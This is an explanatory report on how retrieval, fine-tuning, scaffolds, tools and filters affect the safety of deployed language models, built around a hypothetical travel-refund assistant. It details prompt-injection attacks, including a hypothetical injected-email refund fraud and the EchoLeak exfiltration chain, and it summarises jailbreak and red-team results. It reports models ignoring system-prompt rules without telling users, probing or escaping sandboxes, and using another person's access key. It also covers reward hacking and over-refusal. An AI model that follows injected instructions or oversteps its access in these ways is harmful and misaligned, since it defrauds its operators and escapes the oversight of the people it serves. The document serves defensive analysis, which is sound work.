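Some of the exceptions in the table are less reassuring than they look. Gemma-7B seemed slightly safer with harmless documents, but it was bad at using documents. It correctly answered only 42.5 percent of ordinary questions and declined to answer 22.2 percent, even though the answers were in the supplied paragraphs. Every other model answered at least 63 percent correctly. Zephyr was already so unsafe without documents that it had little room to get worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the real exception, since it did best on the ordinary questions and stayed safe on the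 harmful ones.

What counts as unsafe also depends on the product. Without retrieved documents, Llama-3-8B's other weak categories included unauthorised legal practice and tailored financial advice. An and colleagues accept that an assistant working from a library of statutes may be right to answer legal questions, so some of what they measured as harm would be normal service in some applications.

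### When the documents are on the topic but lack the answer

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) later tested the effects of different kinds of retrieved documents separately. The researchers wrote harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia and used 346 of them to test five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered with no documents, with a set that included the article containing the answer, with articles on the same subject that lacked the answer, and with articles on unrelated safe subjects such as arboretums. The researchers supplied the documents themselves instead of running a live search, so a poor search program could not make a model look safe by missing the article with the answer.

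Articles that contained the answer produced the most harmful replies in all five models. Qwen-2.5-7B gave correct answers to 15.9 percent of the harmful questions with no documents and 82.9 percent with the right article. Even Phi-4-14B, the safest of the five, went from 10.4 to 41.0 percent. (These figures count correct answers. The share that automated judges called harmful was lower but followed the same pattern.)

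Related articles that did not contain the answer had a much weaker effect. The rate of harmful replies returned to roughly its original level or fell below it for three of the models, rose slightly for Phi, and rose clearly only for Qwen. With no documents, Qwen had refused outright to explain how to disperse a chemical agent. With the related articles, it correctly wrote that they did not include instructions, then listed the steps anyway.

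This result narrows the earlier finding. The two teams used different models and questions, which may explain some of the difference. It may also matter that An and colleagues relied on two models to judge whether a paragraph was harmless, whereas Indira Saravanan and Fraser knew which article held the answer and left it out. Some of the paragraphs judged harmless in the earlier study could have come closer to an answer than the judges noticed. Together, the experiments support a firm warning about dangerous material in a document library and a weaker one about harmless material, whose effect depends on the model.

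The models gave the safest results when their input contained unrelated articles, so a longer input does not by itself make them unsafe. However, many of these refusals had little to do with safety. One model had refused a question about causing car crashes, saying it was dangerous. When its input included articles about gardening, it replied instead that it could not find the information. Both replies pass a safety test, but the second gives the developer no reason to expect a refusal if a user uploads a document that contains the answer.

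Retrieval can also make some attacks less effective. An and colleagues used two programs that search for a string of text which, when added to a harmful question, makes a particular model comply. They ran both programs on 50 questions for each of two models. Most of the strings that worked on Llama-3-8B without documents failed once documents were added to its input. Running the programs with documents present raised the success rate, but the new strings also changed the retrieval query, so different documents were fetched and the rate fell again. Because retrieval also made plain harmful questions more likely to succeed, a company that tested its assistant only with jailbreaks copied from elsewhere might wrongly conclude that retrieval had made it safer.

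### Fine-tuning

Instructions and documents change what a model reads, while fine-tuning changes the numbers inside the model. If the travel company fine-tunes on 5,000 old chats in which its staff always found a way to help, none of the examples includes a refusal. The tendency to refuse that the provider trained into the model may then weaken, even though none of the chats is objectionable.

According to a summary by Goh and colleagues, Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can degrade a model's safety even when nobody intends it. Checking the training examples for harmful content is therefore not enough. The size of the loss in a 2023 model is weak evidence of the loss in a model released three years later, so a developer who fine-tunes a current model needs to measure the effect by sending it the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning.

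Training a model on harmless examples can change its behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. *Safety Under Scaffolding* cites work by Taylor and colleagues, who trained models on harmless forms of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the measure of success. The models then misbehaved in unrelated ways. A company that trains its assistant to maximise customer ratings might want to check how the assistant earns them.

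Deliberately removing safety training can have a large effect. Zephyr, which did worst in the retrieval experiment, is a version of Mistral fine-tuned without that training. Without retrieved documents, it gave unsafe replies to 38.5 percent of the harmful questions, compared with 8.7 and 20.5 percent for the two Mistral releases that An and colleagues tested. The comparison is rough because the three models also differ in other ways.

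Fine-tuning can also improve safety, and providers use it, among other methods, to make models safe in the first place. An and colleagues recommend that developers who plan to use retrieval include retrieved documents in some of the safety training, so that the model learns to refuse harmful requests when such documents are present.

### Scaffolds

A scaffold changes which text reaches the model at each step and how many steps come before the final answer. For *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras of Harvard University preregistered the hypotheses and main analysis, then gave six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. The models were the February 2026 versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2.

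The questions came from four benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions:

- BBQ (800 questions) asks about people in a short passage, to see whether the model falls back on stereotypes. Some passages contain the answer, and for the others the right reply is that nobody can tell.
- TruthfulQA (817) asks about matters on which many people hold false beliefs.
- XSTest and OR-Bench (500 together) mix 125 harmful prompts with 375 harmless ones, many of which merely sound dangerous. The model should refuse the former and answer the latter.
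- A sycophancy set (500) has a user with stated opinions ask for the model's view. The model scores by not simply agreeing.

All but the XSTest and OR-Bench prompts were multiple-choice questions.

In the simplest scaffold, called ReAct, the model reasons in steps and may use a calculator, a notepad or a text search of the prompt. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews the draft answer for bias, sycophancy and errors, and the first copy may revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, one call breaks the question into smaller ones, separate workers answer those, and a final call combines their answers.

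Gringras tested six models in four set-ups on 2,617 questions, for a total of 62,808 runs, and analysed 60,112 of them. The 2,696 discarded runs included 2,000 sycophancy runs in which the provider had answered with an older Gemini model, so there are sycophancy results for only five models.

Across all the benchmarks, models answered safely 75.9 percent of the time when asked directly, 75.1 percent with ReAct and 75.0 percent with the critic. Gringras had decided beforehand to treat any difference within 2 percentage points as practically equivalent, and both scaffolds met that standard. Splitting the task lowered the rate of safe answers to 68.6 percent, a fall of 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

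These averages combine very different results for different models. The table shows what happened when Gringras split the task, in percent and percentage points.

| Model | All benchmarks, asked directly | Change | Sycophancy test, asked directly | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | −15.5 | 49.0 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | −15.1 | 34.6 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | −6.9 | 42.5 | +3.3 |
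| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | −6.1 | 32.2 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | +0.9 | 11.0 | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | +0.8 | no data | no data |

On the sycophancy questions, the average change was only 0.4 points, because Opus 4.6 became much more sycophantic and Llama 4 much less so. One possible explanation is that a model sometimes copied the user's political leaning, values or opinions into the smaller questions it wrote for its workers. The final answer was sycophantic in 74.6 percent of those runs, compared with 60.3 percent of the others. Opus 4.6 copied such details for about half of the questions and Llama 4 for about a quarter. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and it does not prove that the copied details caused the sycophancy.

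The critic's small average change also hides opposite effects. When a BBQ passage did not contain the answer, the critic raised accuracy from 96.8 to 98.6 percent. When the passage did contain it, accuracy fell from 84.9 to 67.9 percent. To find out why, Gringras ran another experiment with chains of four calls, changing only how strongly the instructions told the model to look for problems. The most insistent warnings about bias lowered BBQ scores in all six models, by between 2.3 and 22.0 points. Where the passage gave the answer, the share of "cannot be determined" replies rose from 9.4 to 31.6 percent. Equally insistent warnings about common misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six models, by between 0.4 and 18.7 points. A chain with only mild instructions made just as many calls but moved no model's BBQ score by more than 4 points. At least for BBQ, the wording of the instructions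 therefore mattered more than the number of calls.

### Answer options that never reached the workers

Part of the large fall from splitting the task comes from workers not being given all the answer options. In an invented question in the style of BBQ, a nurse and a pilot are waiting at a gate, and one of them has lost a passport. Who lost it? The options are the nurse, the pilot and "can't tell". A model splitting this up might send one worker the question "Who is more likely to lose a passport?" That worker isn't given the "can't tell" option and may well guess. The final call is given the original question with all its options, but it is also given the worker's confident guess.

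Gringras logged the text at each step for a sample of runs. Answer options appeared in half of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only eight of the 423 inputs that then went to workers.

Gringras then restored the missing answer options. On 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 through the usual task-splitting scaffold, and 186 when every worker also received the options and a note to consider them. That recovered about nine-tenths of the loss. DeepSeek recovered about two-thirds of its loss, Mistral slightly less, and GPT-5.2 two-fifths. Llama 4 recovered nothing, scoring 143 with or without the options. Because the change also added an instruction, restoring the options may not explain all of the recovery, and their absence clearly doesn't explain all of the loss. Longer reasoning does not seem to be the cause, since the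 scores of five models changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points when Gringras asked them to reason step by step without splitting the task.

A small test with ready-made software supports the same conclusion. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points with Gringras's splitting scaffold but only 4 with a version from LangChain, a popular toolkit, that also showed every worker the original question. Both scaffolds are called map-reduce, so the name would not help a developer choose between them.

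The format of a question changes the score even when no scaffold removes anything. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in matching multiple-choice and open-ended versions. The figures below are the percentage of safe or correct answers.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 |
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4 | 76.2 |

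On sycophancy, the format changes which model scores best. GPT-5.2 leads in the multiple-choice version with 57.1 percent, and Opus 4.6 leads in the open-ended one with 75.0 percent. The gaps between formats also partly reflect grading, since a fixed rule scored the multiple-choice answers, a model judged the open-ended ones, and the two may err in different ways. In the same experiment, Gringras gave the whole question to three workers and combined their answers. This left the multiple-choice total unchanged at 772 of 1,100 and barely changed the open-ended one, at 837 against 843.

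Anyone who runs these benchmarks through this scaffold should see something like the 7.3-point fall. The fall is weaker evidence that a product built this way would treat its customers worse, because customers rarely send multiple-choice questions. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1 percent of the variation in the results, and the choice of scaffold only 0.5 percent. The scaffold figure is so small partly because opposite effects in different models cancel out.

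The fault that drops answer options in tests can also occur in products, because they split up tasks too. The missing text may then be something other than an answer option. If the travel company's scaffold sends one worker the hotel bill and another the refund policy, the worker with the bill can approve a night that the policy excludes, at a cost of 140 euros.

Missing options do not explain some of the other changes. Splitting the task raised the combined XSTest and OR-Bench score by 8.4 points, and those prompts are not multiple-choice. GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 57.1 percent of the harmless prompts when asked directly and 37.1 percent through the scaffold. Llama 4 refused 94.4 percent of the harmful prompts when asked directly and 83.2 percent through the scaffold. Three-quarters of the prompts are harmless, so a set-up that makes models refuse less of everything can raise the safety score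 even though the models answer more harmful requests.

The study has other weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the work of building the test software and was also one of the models tested. Without that model's results, the fall is 5.6 points, still far outside the 2-point margin. The scaffolds were plain versions with no retrieval or outside tools, so the near-zero result for ReAct may not hold for an agent that reads email. The benchmarks measure bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals, so they don't show how a scaffold would affect help with a cyberattack.

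### What to expect from a wrapper

Subtracting a standard penalty from the scores in a model card won't show how safe a model is inside a wrapper, because the same wrapper affects models differently. If a developer splits tasks among workers and subtracts 7.3 points from the sycophancy score, the estimate will be 9.5 points too high for Opus 4.6 and 26.1 points too low for Llama 4. A combined safety score would not solve the problem either. Gringras estimated the reliability of such a score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.88, and advises against using one to decide whether to release a product.

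Developers can also build scaffolds to improve safety. Gringras cites Rosser and Foerster, who used a program to search many arrangements of cooperating agents and reported that the ones it found improved safety by 79.4 percent. A travel company is unlikely to run such a search, but it can still adjust its scaffold and measure the effect on safety.

What each component adds to or removes from the model's input is a better guide to its effect on safety than the number of components. A document folder that contains a dangerous answer will probably make almost any model less safe. A reviewing step that receives the whole question and has moderate instructions may change very little. For most cases in between, developers have to run the same test cases with and without the component, using the model they intend to ship.

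Testers should also read some of the answers. While testing ready-made agent software, Gringras saw a 48-point gap in factual recall scores that looked like an effect of the scaffold. Gringras then read the answers beside their scores and traced the gap to a faulty text-matching rule in the scoring code.

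## Tools, untrusted content and the filters around the model

The models in Gringras's experiment had no outside tools and read no email, so the worst they could do was give a bad answer. The travel assistant reads messages from strangers and pays out money, so someone can cause a loss by emailing it, without ever opening the chat window. A customer chatting with it at the time may notice nothing.

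A chat test cannot show this failure because it grades only the reply, which may be polite and correct while the harm happens in a tool call. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much either, because the assistant pays refunds of 190 euros every week. This refund is wrong only because of who asked for it, and the model has to infer that from the text. A developer can put labels around the email, but they only help if the model acts on them.

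In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act for its user. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim, and it may work on every assistant that summarises it. Anthropic has also pointed out that an attacker can do more with an assistant that controls a browser, because the assistant can open pages, fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

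### Harmful requests to a chatbot and to a browser agent

An early experiment found that models that refused openly harmful requests as chatbots often attempted them when given a browser. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (Kumar et al., 2024) tested browser agents on 100 harmful tasks. When people reworded the requests, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 98 of the tasks and one built on o1-preview attempted 63.

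These were jailbreaks, because the harmful request came from the user. The researchers also counted attempts, which may not have succeeded. Both models are long out of date, so the numbers are weak evidence about a current product.

Safeguards can still be weaker when a model acts than when it chats. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it found the model more open to misuse when it operated a computer through the screen. Anthropic also asked an older model, Opus 4.5, to review its internal reports on Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 concluded that the safeguards were less robust in computer use than in direct conversation, especially when a harmful request looked like ordinary work. Anthropic found its assessment largely fair.

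The refusal rate on 112 harmful computer tasks later fell from 89.3 percent for the previous model to 81.7 percent for Opus 4.8, then rose to 93.75 percent for Opus 5. Anthropic attributed the drop mostly to Opus 4.8 being more willing to start a task without asking what it was for.

### One email, from the inbox to a refund

A fraudster buys a non-refundable ticket from the travel company for 190 euros. He then sends the company's shared inbox an email that looks like a notice from a Lisbon hotel about its breakfast hours. The email contains hidden instructions for any assistant reading it to refund his booking.

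Two days later, a customer staying at that hotel asks the assistant when breakfast starts. The retrieval code searches the inbox for the hotel's name, finds the fraudster's email and adds it to the model's input. The model requests a refund of 190 euros on the fraudster's booking. The refund code checks that the sum is no more than 200 euros and pays it. The model then tells the customer that breakfast starts at seven.

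The company could have stopped the attack at almost every stage.

| Stage | What could stop the attack | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | A check that the sender controls the hotel's real address | Small hotels write from all sorts of addresses, and an attacker may have taken over a real one |
| Retrieval code selects the email | Fetching only emails linked to this customer's booking, and removing invisible text | The attacker may know a customer's booking number, and can put the order in visible text |
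| The email enters the model's input | A detector that scans retrieved text for orders to the model | An order can look like ordinary business correspondence |
| The model chooses its next step | Training to ignore orders in documents | Training makes failures rarer without ruling them out |
| The refund code receives the request | A check that the booking belongs to the customer in the chat and that the policy allows a refund | The check may have a bug, or the records may be wrong |
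| The money leaves | A delay, a daily limit or an employee's approval | An employee with fifty refunds to approve may not look closely |
| The customer reads the reply | Nothing, though an alert about unusual refunds may help the company recover the money | The output filter receives only a sentence about breakfast |

Neither of the company's two filters helps here. The input filter checks customers' messages, so it never receives the email. The output filter looks for card numbers and insults, and it runs after the company has already paid. The 200-euro limit doesn't block the fraudster's request for 190 euros, so the only remaining safeguard is the model's judgment.

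The check in the refund code is the best place to stop the fraudster. It compares the booking number in the request with the booking of the person in the chat, and no wording in the email can change the result. The other defences all depend to some extent on how well he writes.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a similar flaw in a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their own emails, files and chats. An outsider could have used the flaw, which Aim Security called EchoLeak, to extract private data by sending an employee one email, even if the employee never clicked on anything.

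The attack had to get past several defences. The researchers worded the email as if it were advice to a human reader, and Microsoft's injection detector let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, retrieval placed the email in the model's input beside confidential material. The model followed the email's instructions and wrote confidential details into the web address of an image. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites but missed links in a less common format. The employee's browser then loaded the image automatically, which sent out the address and the data in it. A browser rule blocked requests to most outside servers but allowed some Microsoft services, and one of those could pass the request on.

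Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers. Testing the model alone could have revealed that it sometimes obeys text in an email, but not that the link removal had a gap, that images loaded automatically or that the browser rule was too permissive. Microsoft could have stopped the attack by fixing any one of those three weaknesses, without changing the model. Improving the model would have fixed none of them, so later attacks could still have used them.

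### How attackers place, disguise and improve an injection

An attacker can put an injection anywhere the application will read it: an email, a web page, a shared document, a code comment, or a tool's output. In a browser, the model may read it in the page's text or in a screenshot. Some injections are made to look like messages from the developer or the user, and others like a routine step in the task. The second kind is probably more of a worry for the travel assistant, because its instructions include steps for processing a claim, and an extra step in a hotel's email may not look out of place.

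Attackers also differ in how they find their wording. Someone with little time can copy known attacks from a list. A more serious attacker tests attacks on one model and sends the successful ones to another, or uses a program that adjusts each attempt after a failure. Shade, from the security firm Gray Swan, is one such program, and it combines automated search with ideas from human attackers.

The choice of attacker can determine a test's result, and a score of zero may just mean that the tester's attacks were out of date. The original version of Shade found no successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models in coding environments. Anthropic and Gray Swan therefore trained a stronger version against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older models, and it succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. In browser tests, Opus 4.8 had a near-zero failure rate against the old automated attacks,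 so Anthropic brought in professional red-teamers, and 31.5 percent of the attempts with their new attacks succeeded.

These tests are harsher than real life in some ways. The attacker can practise on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts at each. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually lack both advantages, because they don't know how the target works and risk detection each time they try. This is only partly reassuring for the travel company, because a fraudster can send emails for free and can tell whether one worked by checking whether the money arrived.

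### The same model in coding, computer use and a browser

In February 2026, VentureBeat described the results for Opus 4.6 as coming from one attack tried in two settings. In a coding environment, the attack failed even with 200 attempts. In computer use, where the model controls the screen with a mouse and keyboard, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. With 200 attempts, the attack succeeded in 78.6 percent of scenarios, or 57.1 percent with Anthropic's safeguards on.

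The figures of 0 and 78.6 percent are both correct, but the difference between them reflects a change of attacker as well as a change of product. Anthropic had switched to a stronger attacker for computer use because Opus 4.5 had reached 0 percent against the old one. Opus 4.6 also scored 0 percent against the old attacker in computer use, as long as it used extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason at length before it acts.

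The next table combines results from three of Anthropic's cards. In each cell, the first figure is the share of attempts that succeeded and the second is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Attackers had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use and 10 in the browser. Extended thinking was on except in the browser row for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic reported that model's safeguarded browser result only with extended thinking off.

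| Model and product type | No extra safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% / 78.6% | 9.7% / 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, browser | 0.49% / 2.83% | 0.08% / 0.77% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% / 57.5% | 2.09% / 37.5% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% / 50.0% | 5.11% / 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% / 62.8% | 0.5% / 3.9% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% / 32.5% | 0.18% / 10.0% |
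| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% / 7.1% | 0.25% / 7.1% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% / 8.5% | 0% / 0% |

The attacks became harder between the tests of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so the table doesn't show that Opus 4.8 was worse in coding or in the browser. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are easier to compare because their results without safeguards come from the same three sets of scenarios and attacks. Opus 5 did much better on all three.

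No type of product is reliably the safest. Computer use was by far the worst for Opus 4.6, and the browser was the worst for Opus 4.8. For Opus 5, the browser had the highest share of successful attempts, but coding had the highest share of broken scenarios. All the successful attempts against Opus 5 in computer use were in one of the 14 scenarios, so the average understates the risk for a company whose product resembles that scenario.

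Even extended thinking has no consistent effect on safety. Turning it on reduced the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 17.44 to 7.03 percent in coding, but raised it from 17.8 to 31.5 percent in the browser. A developer who turns on extended thinking to get better answers has created a new configuration, and can't tell from the coding result whether it is more or less safe.

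The result in the last row of the table led to the most optimistic headline, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026). The article reported an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios, but noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that nobody may ever fully solve the problem. The zero applies to Opus 5 with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, which scans the text that tools return for injected instructions and uses a second check to block dangerous tool calls. Without these safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios, or 15 with extended thinking off. Even with the safeguards, zero successes in 129 scenarios doesn't rule out a small failure rate.

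Mythos 5, a less robust model, did just as well behind the same safeguards. Without them, it was about as easy to attack in the browser as Opus 4.8, with successful attacks in 71 of the 129 scenarios, but in auto mode no attacks succeeded. Based on the bare models' results, a buyer would choose Opus 5 over Mythos 5 for a browser product, but for a product with auto mode, this test gives no reason to prefer either. The travel company doesn't get auto mode by buying access to the model, so the difference between the bare models still matters for its assistant.

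### A newer card and a harder benchmark

The September card for Fable 5.1 includes results by product type from Gray Swan's collection of competition attacks. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 4.1 percent chance of succeeding in computer use, 0.3 percent in coding and 0.0 percent in tool use, where the model calls software directly, as the travel assistant does. Gray Swan ran these tests without safeguards against prompt injection, but with Anthropic's general filters for dangerous requests on. In about half of the coding runs, those filters redirected the request to Opus 4.8, so the coding figure covers both models. This seems to have made little difference to safety, since attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 runs answered by Opus 4.8 and four of 5,471 answered by Fable 5.1.

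Anthropic also reported new results for Opus 5 on the enlarged benchmark, to which Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 4.8 percent, compared with 2.0 percent in July. The switch to testing with filters on may account for part of the difference. Opus 5 hadn't become weaker, but a travel company that had copied the July figure into its risk assessment would now be using a number less than half the newer estimate.

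Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published numbers like these, although VentureBeat presented Anthropic as the only AI developer that does so. OpenAI reported tests of resistance to prompt injection in its system card for GPT-5 (2025), and Google described automated attacks on its own models in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The three companies use different attacks and scenarios, so readers cannot rank the models by comparing the companies' own figures.

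Gray Swan's benchmark allows a more direct comparison. Among models from developers other than Anthropic, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust in the September results, with a 9.2 percent chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent. Anthropic chose which results to publish, and the other companies' models may or may not have had extra safeguards running. Even so, the gaps are large enough to matter to a developer choosing a model.

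### Why two filters may be worth only one

A filter can make an application much safer than its model. How much safer depends on which attacks the filter catches, and the calculation is similar to the earlier one for the refund code:

P(harm) = P(the model follows the attack) × P(the filter misses it, given that the model would follow it)

Suppose the travel company sends its assistant 1,000 test attacks. The model alone would follow 100 of them, and the filter, tested separately, misses 100. If the failures are independent, the filter misses 10 of the 100 attacks the model would follow, so 1 percent of all the attacks succeed. But if the filter misses exactly the attacks the model would follow, all 100 succeed, which is 10 percent. The filter then adds no protection, even though it caught 90 percent of the attacks in its own test.

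Most real cases probably lie in between. For a model that fails at rate p, a filter that fails at rate q and a correlation of ρ between the two kinds of failure,

P(harm) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

With both rates at 10 percent and a modest correlation of 0.3, this gives 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, or 3.7 percent. A developer who multiplied the two rates would get 1 percent and underestimate the risk by almost three-quarters.

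The model and the filter probably miss some of the same attacks. If the people who trained each of them worked mainly with English examples, an injection in Portuguese may get past both. An instruction worded like a routine business notice may also get past both, as in EchoLeak. One of Anthropic's detectors, which it calls a probe, uses the model's own internal representations of the text, so if the model represents a malicious email as harmless, the probe may misclassify it too. Attackers increase this correlation by concentrating on attempts that already get past one of the defences.

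Safeguards from the same company, placed around the same model (Opus 4.8), worked much better in some products than in others. They let through about 2 percent of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded in the browser, 30 percent in coding and 72 percent in computer use. These figures are approximate because they are ratios between separate runs. In computer use, the safeguards reduced the share of successful attempts from 7.14 to 5.11 percent, but an attacker given 200 attempts still broke about as many scenarios as without them.

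Filters can improve without any change in the model. When Anthropic improved the safeguards around its browser extension, the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 fell from 7.6 to 1.4 percent. Without any safeguards, the rate was 8.0 percent, so the older ones had stopped very few attacks.

A developer can also make a filter too strict. Hotels' emails often contain instructions, such as asking guests to show a passport or call before a late arrival. If 2,000 legitimate emails arrive each day and the filter blocks 1 percent of them, 20 are lost daily, and some of the affected customers will be waiting for a refund. Anthropic accepted slightly more risk to reduce this problem. With its updated browser safeguards for Opus 4.6, attackers succeeded in 0.77 percent of scenarios, up from 0.26 percent with the previous version, but the safeguards raised only a fifteenth as many false alarms in real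 traffic.

Sometimes a layer of protection has no measurable benefit. Anthropic used to add a reminder to the files that Claude Code reads, telling the model to consider whether the contents were malicious. By May 2026 it could no longer measure any security benefit from the reminder with any of its models, and removed it. Companies that add protections after each incident but never test the product without them won't find out which ones they could drop.

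Filters help most when they check different things. One half of auto mode examines incoming text, and the other half examines outgoing actions. An email about breakfast may pass the first check, but the second might flag a refund on a stranger's booking in the middle of a conversation about breakfast. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft similarly combines carefully worded system prompts, a technique called spotlighting that sets untrusted text apart from the rest of the input, and a separate detector called Prompt Shields.

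### Limits on what a tool can do

A filter estimates whether a piece of text or an action is dangerous, and it will sometimes be wrong. A limit in the tool's code doesn't require that judgment. If the refund tool takes the booking number from the customer's login and gives the model no way to enter another one, the fraudster's email cannot trigger a refund on his booking, whether the model fails on 10 percent of attacks or on all of them.

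Other limits reduce a loss without preventing it. Ten refunds of 190 euros on the fraudster's ticket would each pass the 200-euro check and cost the company 1,900 euros if nothing else in the code stopped them. A rule that total refunds on a booking cannot exceed its price would cap the loss at 190 euros. The company could also split the work between two model calls. The first would read the emails and return only a date, an amount and a booking number. The second would have the refund tool but never see the emails. An injection might then falsify the amount, but it could no longer give instructions to the model that issues refunds.

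Microsoft has developed FIDES, a more general version of this idea. It tracks which data came from untrusted sources, and ordinary code blocks certain actions if such data has influenced them. This could be awkward for the travel assistant. The customer with the cancelled flight to Lisbon got her refund partly because of a hotel's email, and the software would class the hotel as an untrusted source, just like the fraudster. Under a strict rule, every claim of that kind would go to an employee, and the company would lose much of the benefit of the assistant.

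A rule in the system prompt is not a limit in this sense, because the model can break it. While monitoring its own staff's use of Opus 5, Anthropic found a case in which the system prompt told a near-final version not to fetch web pages with a command-line program. The model's reasoning mentioned the rule and then justified ignoring it, and the model fetched the page without telling the user. In another case, an earlier version tried to get around the network restrictions of a sandbox, which is a closed-off environment for running programs. The attempt failed because the sandbox didn't have the weakness it relied on. Attempts to get around restrictions or safety filters appeared in less than 0.01 percent of the replies Anthropic monitored. They happened while the model was trying to finish the user's task, with no attacker involved.

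Limits on what a model can access may also have gaps. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Passwords and access keys that people forget to remove are another weak point. A user asked Opus 4.6 to submit code, but the model wasn't logged in to the service. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched an internal system, found an access key that it identified as someone else's, and used it.

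A tool's limits are easy to test. The travel company's developers can call the refund tool directly, without the model, using one customer's login and another customer's booking number. If the tool issues the refund, the company is relying on the model and its filters to prevent theft. This test takes a few seconds and gives the same result each time, whereas a test of the model needs many attempts and produces only a failure rate.

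Some harms leave the company with nothing to limit, such as a reply that recommends a hotel's airport shuttle. An attacker may also request a refund that passes every check in the code. Suppose a dishonest hotel and its guest agree to claim for a night she never spent there. She is logged in, the booking is hers, her flight really was cancelled and the policy covers the extra night. The only false statement is in the hotel's email, which is also the company's only evidence of the stay. The code cannot catch this, and neither can a filter that looks for hidden instructions, because the email contains none. If an employee phoned the hotel, it would confirm the stay.

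## Changes to a product after its safety tests

Suppose the travel company's developers fix the refund code, test the whole assistant in March and are happy with the results. In April the provider points its alias at a new snapshot. In May the claims department uploads a new hotel policy, and a developer adds a line to the system prompt asking for friendlier replies. By June, customers are using a version of the assistant that nobody has tested, although its name, web page and 200-euro limit are the same.

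### What can change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes made to a product after its safety tests into three layers. Changes at the model layer affect the weights, the numbers inside the model that are set during training. A provider may train the model further, replace it with a smaller one trained to imitate it (distillation), or store the weights less precisely so that the model costs less to run (quantisation).

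System-layer changes affect what surrounds the weights: the system prompt, the filters, retrieval, the tools, the computing power allowed for each answer, and routing (the choice of which model or server handles a request). Surface-layer changes depend on where users access the model. A provider's chat site may behave differently from its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, even if both show the same model name. A provider may also swap models in the middle of a conversation.

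Changing the model can break filters that read its internal representations, as Anthropic's probe does. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, by Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, reports that shifting these representations by about one degree cut such filters' score from 85 to 50 percent, where 50 is no better than guessing. The filters' average confidence fell by only 14 percent, and 72 percent of their errors came with high confidence, so a developer watching for uncertain verdicts might have missed the failure. The shifts were artificial, so the result doesn't show how often real updates cause such failures, but it is a good reason to retest a filter of this kind after replacing the model.

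Other changes happen without a release. A hotel policy that was correct in March may be out of date by June, and the assistant will still cite it. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) warns that a stale or poisoned document can make a wrong answer look better supported by giving it a citation. The way people use the product also changes. OpenAI said in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, so tests based on the previous year's conversations would have contained too little of it. Attacks can change overnight. If someone posts a wording that gets refunds out of the travel assistant, the risk R(m, c, a, h) rises because a has changed, even though m and c have not.

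Most current models don't learn from their users while in service, so for now a snapshot can stay fixed between releases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that this kind of learning has not arrived at scale in the leading models, and describes what could happen if it did. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so a model that learned from their satisfaction might gradually refuse less, without anyone attacking it. Deleting a bad document from a retrieval system is easy, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful lesson from a model's weights.

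### Whether outsiders can tell what a provider is running

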